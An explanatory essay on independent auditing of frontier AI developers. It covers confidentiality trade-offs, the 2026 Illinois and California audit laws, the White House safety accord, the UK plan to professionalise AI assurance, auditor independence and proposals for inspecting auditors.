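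It also matters who is accountable for such a document. A system card or risk report is usually issued in the company's name, and readers should check whether a named person has signed it. By contrast, American law requires senior executives and most directors to sign a stock market filing like Anthropic's, and investors can sue over serious misstatements. That may be why Anthropic's clearest statement about its threshold appeared there. METR's assessment does not lead with a responsible individual either, since METR asks readers to cite the organisation as its author. Brundage and colleagues cite research finding that financial audits improved once lead auditors had to sign their findings.

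Developers' reports are most useful when they make claims that others can prove wrong. Brundage and colleagues complain that most safety claims are too vague to verify. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was an exception because it gave a number that METR could compare with the private figures, and the comparison exposed a problem. If Anthropic had written only that AI was making its research "significantly faster", there would have been no specific claim to correct.

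### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Anthropic says the redacted evidence could help other companies move faster. Withholding it protects Anthropic's commercial interest, but there is also a safety argument, because rivals who learned which uses of AI speed up research the most could shorten the time everyone has to prepare. This argument gets stronger as an assessment reveals more about how the acceleration works.

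Developers also withhold information that could help attackers, such as details of how a model might assist in making biological or chemical weapons, because a full account of the danger would partly serve as instructions. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Each outside assessor adds another place where secrets can leak, and an assessor who works for several rivals might carry ideas from one to another. Privacy and export laws also restrict some material.

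The worry about leaks is realistic, as METR itself had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. It had already described its precautions in February, setting out six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

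Brundage and colleagues accept most of the developers' case, but they argue that if the public cannot see the evidence, someone independent has to see it on the public's behalf. Companies already show their secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their systems. Assessors of AI developers could likewise work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, with each person seeing only part of the material.

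They also propose giving the full report to the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary to the public. The summary would give the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions, with a statement from the assessor that it is fair. Such a statement would have been useful in August, when Anthropic's public report was more definite than its private one. METR, which had read both, could say so only in November.

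New technology might eventually reduce the conflict. One approach is to run an outsider's test inside a sealed computing environment, so that the developer does not see the questions and the tester does not see the model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it, but only with small models not used in products. Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a company show that a statement about its data is true without revealing the data, but they are still far too slow for frontier models.

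None of this fully answers Anthropic's objection. Brundage and colleagues take the idea of a "transparency-security trade-off" from arms control, where the facts that would reassure the other side are often the ones a country most needs to hide. Evidence about how AI speeds up research at Anthropic is probably of that kind. Showing it to METR solved part of the problem, because one independent group has now looked at it, but everyone else has to trust METR's judgement on evidence that its own researchers found hard to interpret.

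Letting a second assessor read the full report under the same confidentiality terms would help more than publishing a longer version. That assessor could say publicly whether the full report supports METR's conclusions, particularly the one about bottlenecks. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report, along with whatever else Anthropic knows on the subject. Either step would let a few more people see the evidence without giving it to competitors, though each extra reader adds to the risk of a leak.

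## Who may audit, and who checks the auditors: new US rules and the UK roadmap

METR needed only Anthropic's permission to assess Anthropic, and no public body had decided whether METR was competent or independent. Two American states passed laws in 2026 that will change this. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but it has no register of auditors. California will keep a register of AI auditors from 2029, though its new laws don't require anyone to hire an auditor.

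### Illinois: a yearly audit for the largest developers

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to also require an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that built an equally capable model below that computing threshold would not have to be audited, so the law may cover less as training becomes more efficient.

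From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophe here is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped somebody make a biological weapon. The auditor checks whether the developer has met these duties. Each developer decides which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release, so two companies with very different limits could both receive favourable reports. The audit does not cover bias or everyday accuracy.

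The audit duty starts on the same day as the framework duty, so the first auditors will have little history to examine. The law also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer that hires its auditor late in 2028 might not publish the result until 2029.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. Nobody approves the auditor in advance, so the developer is the first to judge whether a firm qualifies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

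The auditor is entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to work on its premises and restricting note-taking and copying. An auditor who could take no notes could hardly keep the file that the accountants' standard requires. One solution would be to store the file at the developer's offices, sealed so that only the auditor and an inspector could open it.

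The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power. It must also explain the method, name everyone on the audit team and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. The law doesn't require the report to state whether the assurance is reasonable or limited, so readers will have to judge that from the description of the work.

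Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and even on request they are entitled only to a redacted version. The developer must keep the full report, which officials may well need in an investigation, for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

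A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. It is also about the lowest estimate for a single review at the second of the four AI Assurance Levels, so the first fine might be no more than the audit would cost. Only the attorney general can sue. An auditor who does careless work faces no penalty under the law.

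Illinois has avoided a problem New York City had, where nobody could tell whether an employer without an audit needed one. From 1 January 2027, every large frontier developer in Illinois must file a disclosure statement or face a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. If a company on that list has published no audit by 2030, outsiders will know something is wrong.

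### California: a register and a designation

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on auditors on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. Only AB 1405 binds auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

The ban applies only to "covered" audits, which are audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, although the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes it as applying to any AI audit. The ban probably wouldn't apply to a study like METR's of how fast a company's research is accelerating, or to many private certification audits.

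To register, an auditor supplies contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor uses and give the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. But registration requires no exam or minimum qualification. The auditor must print its registration number on its advertisements. Some customers will take the number as a sign of quality, although the agency has to state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

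Registered auditors do have to meet standards once they start work. Their reports must describe the limits of the audit, including gaps in the evidence or access. They must keep the supporting documents for ten years, and they may not punish employees who report misconduct. That last rule could matter a great deal, because often only an employee knows that a colleague wrote the conclusions before looking at the evidence, as Delve's accuser alleges happened there. The auditor signs the report but can be a corporation, so California, unlike Illinois, does not guarantee a named person.

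Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on reports and independence instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates those who break the law. The agency may investigate other auditors when it receives a complaint, and it can remove them from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 itself sets no fines and requires no routine inspections. New York City also relied mainly on complaints to enforce its hiring law, and found very little.

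The second law, SB 813, creates a higher status for auditors, "independent verification organisation". The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the law takes effect on 1 January and calls the scheme voluntary. Under the final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for this status and the procedures for suspending or removing it. The first organisations may therefore not receive the status until after that date.

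SB 813 became much weaker on its way through the legislature. A version analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, with a minimum level based on legal requirements and an advanced level based on best practice. The final law has no commission. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is good enough. GovBuddy's summary, marked as verified on 15 September, still describes the commission, although the legal text below it doesn't include one.

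The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are realistic, but their employers will help choose the criteria for their own auditors.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend legislation for licensing AI auditors, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised on the bills in Illinois and California. Licensing would be a stronger check than California's register if the state could refuse unqualified applicants.

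### How the independence rules would work

The definitions of independence in Illinois and in California's AB 1405 differ enough to give different answers about the same auditor:

| Situation | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| The audit firm owns shares in the developer | Barred | Barred if the holding could reasonably be expected to impair its judgement |
| The audit firm designed the controls it will check | No express ban, though general auditing standards may rule it out | Barred if its part in the design was material |
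| A team member left the developer six months ago after running the work under audit | Allowed, but the report must disclose the conflict | Barred from that audit |
| A team member starts negotiating for a job with the developer the day after the audit ends | Allowed | Allowed |
| The developer pays a normal fee, whatever the result | Allowed | Allowed |

Licensed accountants in California follow their profession's own rules instead of those in the right-hand column. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company soon afterward therefore still has a reason to please it.

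### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord, whose text the American Presidency Project hosts. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists the accord's four parts as internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. A committee of each company's directors is to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports.

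Trump called the accord "morally binding". He planned a board of about ten people to oversee it, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms more critically as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. The accord allows for the four steps to be made law later.

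The accord does not define who counts as an independent auditor. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, focused on this gap in a critical article in November (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She argues that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls and agree a scope that left out the biggest risks, and its customers could still mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business relationships before work starts, and independent checks on the quality of their work.

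Schellman sells this kind of work and certified Anthropic's AI management system, so stricter entry rules could bring it business from the accord's signatories. A-LIGN, another certifier, has a similar interest. One of its auditors made a similar plea in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them. The criticism still has merit, because the gap is plain from the accord and price competition is a real danger when buyers can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The certifiers' interest matters more in deciding what the qualifications should be. A rule based on accreditation would suit Schellman and A-LIGN, but METR, which has far more experience with unreleased frontier models, might not qualify. Desai concedes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills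 the other lacks.

Congress could settle the question. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, includes a part on independent verification, but it has no legal force. Illinois has already prepared for a federal law by agreeing to accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own if those rules require audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The accord is very unlikely to meet that condition because it has no binding requirements.

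### The British plan to build a profession first

In September 2025, the UK government asked why the market for assurance was not producing better auditors, and what would help. It did not order any company to have an audit.

The UK government valued the AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, with more than 524 companies and about 12,500 employees, though independent third-party firms made up a fairly small part of it. Buyers could not easily judge the quality of the services, and no accredited organisation issued the existing certificates for individual skills. The government also cited research by the World Privacy Forum suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Other barriers were a shortage of skilled people, poor access to information and too little joint research.

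It considered three ways to raise quality:

| Option | What it would certify or accredit | Attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | Individual assessors | Buyers could see that a firm employs qualified people | Nobody has agreed which skills an assessor needs |
| Process certification | A particular method, such as a bias audit | Different firms would work consistently | Methods are still changing, and certification is slow and expensive |
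| Accreditation | The assurance firm | The mark is familiar and can be recognised abroad | Few suitable standards exist |

The government cited cybersecurity as an example of process certification. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international cybersecurity scheme, takes six months to a year on average. An AI test could be out of date by the time its certification was complete. A certificate might also imply that experts agreed on a method when they did not.

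The UK government chose to professionalise AI assurance. A consortium would spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics, working out which skills assessors need and mapping the information they require from clients. Certification or registration of individuals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. The government thought it was too early to set up a regulator for the profession. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications for the first round due to open in spring 2026.

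UKAS has since begun accrediting firms that certify AI management systems. But this is only one kind of assurance work, and it requires much less knowledge of AI models than testing the models does.

Starting with people makes sense if the main problem is a lack of skills. Research for the government by the Alan Turing Institute supports that view, finding that firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use, and that newcomers have no clear way into the work. But the four barriers the government named did not include a lack of independence, and even a qualified auditor is paid by the company under audit. A code of ethics may help auditors refuse improper requests, particularly if breaking it could end their careers, but a voluntary code carries no such penalty.

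### When the audited company chooses and pays

Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result for its compulsory audits, and California does the same for designated verification organisations. These bans stop the crudest kind of pressure, but an auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract. Suppose an auditor charges a developer $1 million a year and hopes to keep the work for another four years. If an unfavourable report makes the developer 40 percentage points more likely to hire someone else, the auditor can expect to lose $1.6 million in fees by writing it, even if the current contract doesn't mention the result.

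Fear of ruin does not always prevent an auditor from failing, even though its reputation is usually said to be worth more than any one client. The Transparency Coalition's example of this risk to reputation is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts and collapsed after the energy company's fraud came out. Such fear may work even less well for frontier AI, where outsiders see redacted reports and may never learn that an audit was poor.

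Disclosure is the easiest remedy, though a reader who learns of a conflict still can't tell how far it affected the result. Illinois requires the audit report to list conflicts of interest, but not the fee or the share of the auditor's income that comes from that client. Both would be more informative than a general statement that the firm manages its conflicts. American listed companies also have to tell investors when they change auditors and whether they disagreed with the previous one, and Illinois could require AI developers to disclose the same.

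Cooling-off periods apply to the auditor's staff and don't address the firm's wish to keep the client. California's 12-month rule for people who come from the audited company is sensible, and the burden is modest even in a small field, because a former Google researcher could still audit Meta. California has no matching rule for people who leave to join the audited company. Such a rule would be harder on staff, and audit firms might struggle to recruit good researchers if taking the job meant they couldn't accept an offer from a leading laboratory for a year. Restricting the ban to senior members of the audit team would reduce this problem.

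Assigning auditors addresses the cause of the problem, and there is some evidence that it works. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

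The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of assignment. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a developer's safety controls work. Still, Illinois could copy much of the arrangement. Large developers already have to share the state's costs of running the law. The state could collect audit fees the same way and draw each developer's auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms. The developer could object to a firm that also worked for a close rival, but would have to give reasons.

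Donations can also pay for outside reviews, as they do at METR, but the developer may still supply something valuable. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack on Hugging Face involving an OpenAI model. The credits paid for a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. OpenAI was supplying both a large part of the investigation's resources and one of the investigators' tools. METR could reduce its dependence on OpenAI's model by repeating a sample of the analysis with another company's model.

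### An inspector for the auditors

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), with power to register the firms that audit listed companies, set their standards, inspect their work and punish them. California's agency will keep a register of AI auditors and can remove them from it, but nothing in AB 1405 requires it to examine an auditor's work unless someone complains. Illinois has not assigned anyone to oversee AI auditors.

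Routine inspection can be effective even if it covers only a sample. Suppose an auditor has copied its conclusions in four of its 20 reports. An inspector who picks five reports at random has about a 72% chance of picking at least one of those four. The inspector would still have to recognise the copying, which is why the working papers matter. In Illinois, so few companies are likely to qualify that an inspector could review every audit. The difficulty would be finding inspectors who understand frontier models and do not work for a developer or an auditor.

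In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was planning to relax some of the audit rules introduced after the Enron scandal (Umesh, 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*). Accounting firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. Their resistance does not show whether the rules are worth keeping, but it is a reminder that auditors profit from compulsory audits. A legislature deciding how much auditing AI needs should therefore not rely mainly on the people who would do it.

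### Small developers and scarce experts

Cost is a weak objection to the Illinois law because of its revenue threshold. A review at the lowest AI Assurance Level might cost $600,000, which is 0.12% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, compared with 12% for one with $5 million. Small developers could still face the expense if large customers demand the same audits from everyone, as happened with SOC 2. Desai, whose firm would do some of this work, warns that a process too expensive for small companies would leave gaps in the market, and wants requirements that match the risk.

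The shortage of experts is harder to solve. An auditor of a frontier developer has to understand model behaviour, security, internal controls and evidence, and most of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. If Illinois sets a high standard of competence, developers will have only a few firms to choose from, but under a low standard accountants may produce well-organised reports on systems they do not understand. Even good auditors lack reliable methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that tests that measure what the assessor wants to know remain notoriously hard to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

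This is a reason to phase audits in, and Illinois has allowed about 18 months between signing the law and the first audits. But it does little to justify waiting until the profession is ready, because demand for audits helps create the profession. The British plan depends on universities and training companies preparing people for jobs that no law yet requires anyone to fill.

### Audits as a legal shield

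A developer may want an audit mainly to use in court. An early version of California's SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise.

Such a rule would have made the conflict of interest worse by rewarding certification. A certificate could save a developer millions in damages, so the developer would have had a strong reason to pay for one and to look for the certifier most likely to grant it. Supporters can point out that few companies will use a voluntary scheme without some reward.

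Under the final law, an audit that follows its standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for damages, so the court decides how much weight to give it. If the developer released the harmful model after the audit, the report may still show that the developer took its procedures seriously, but not that anyone outside the company examined that model.
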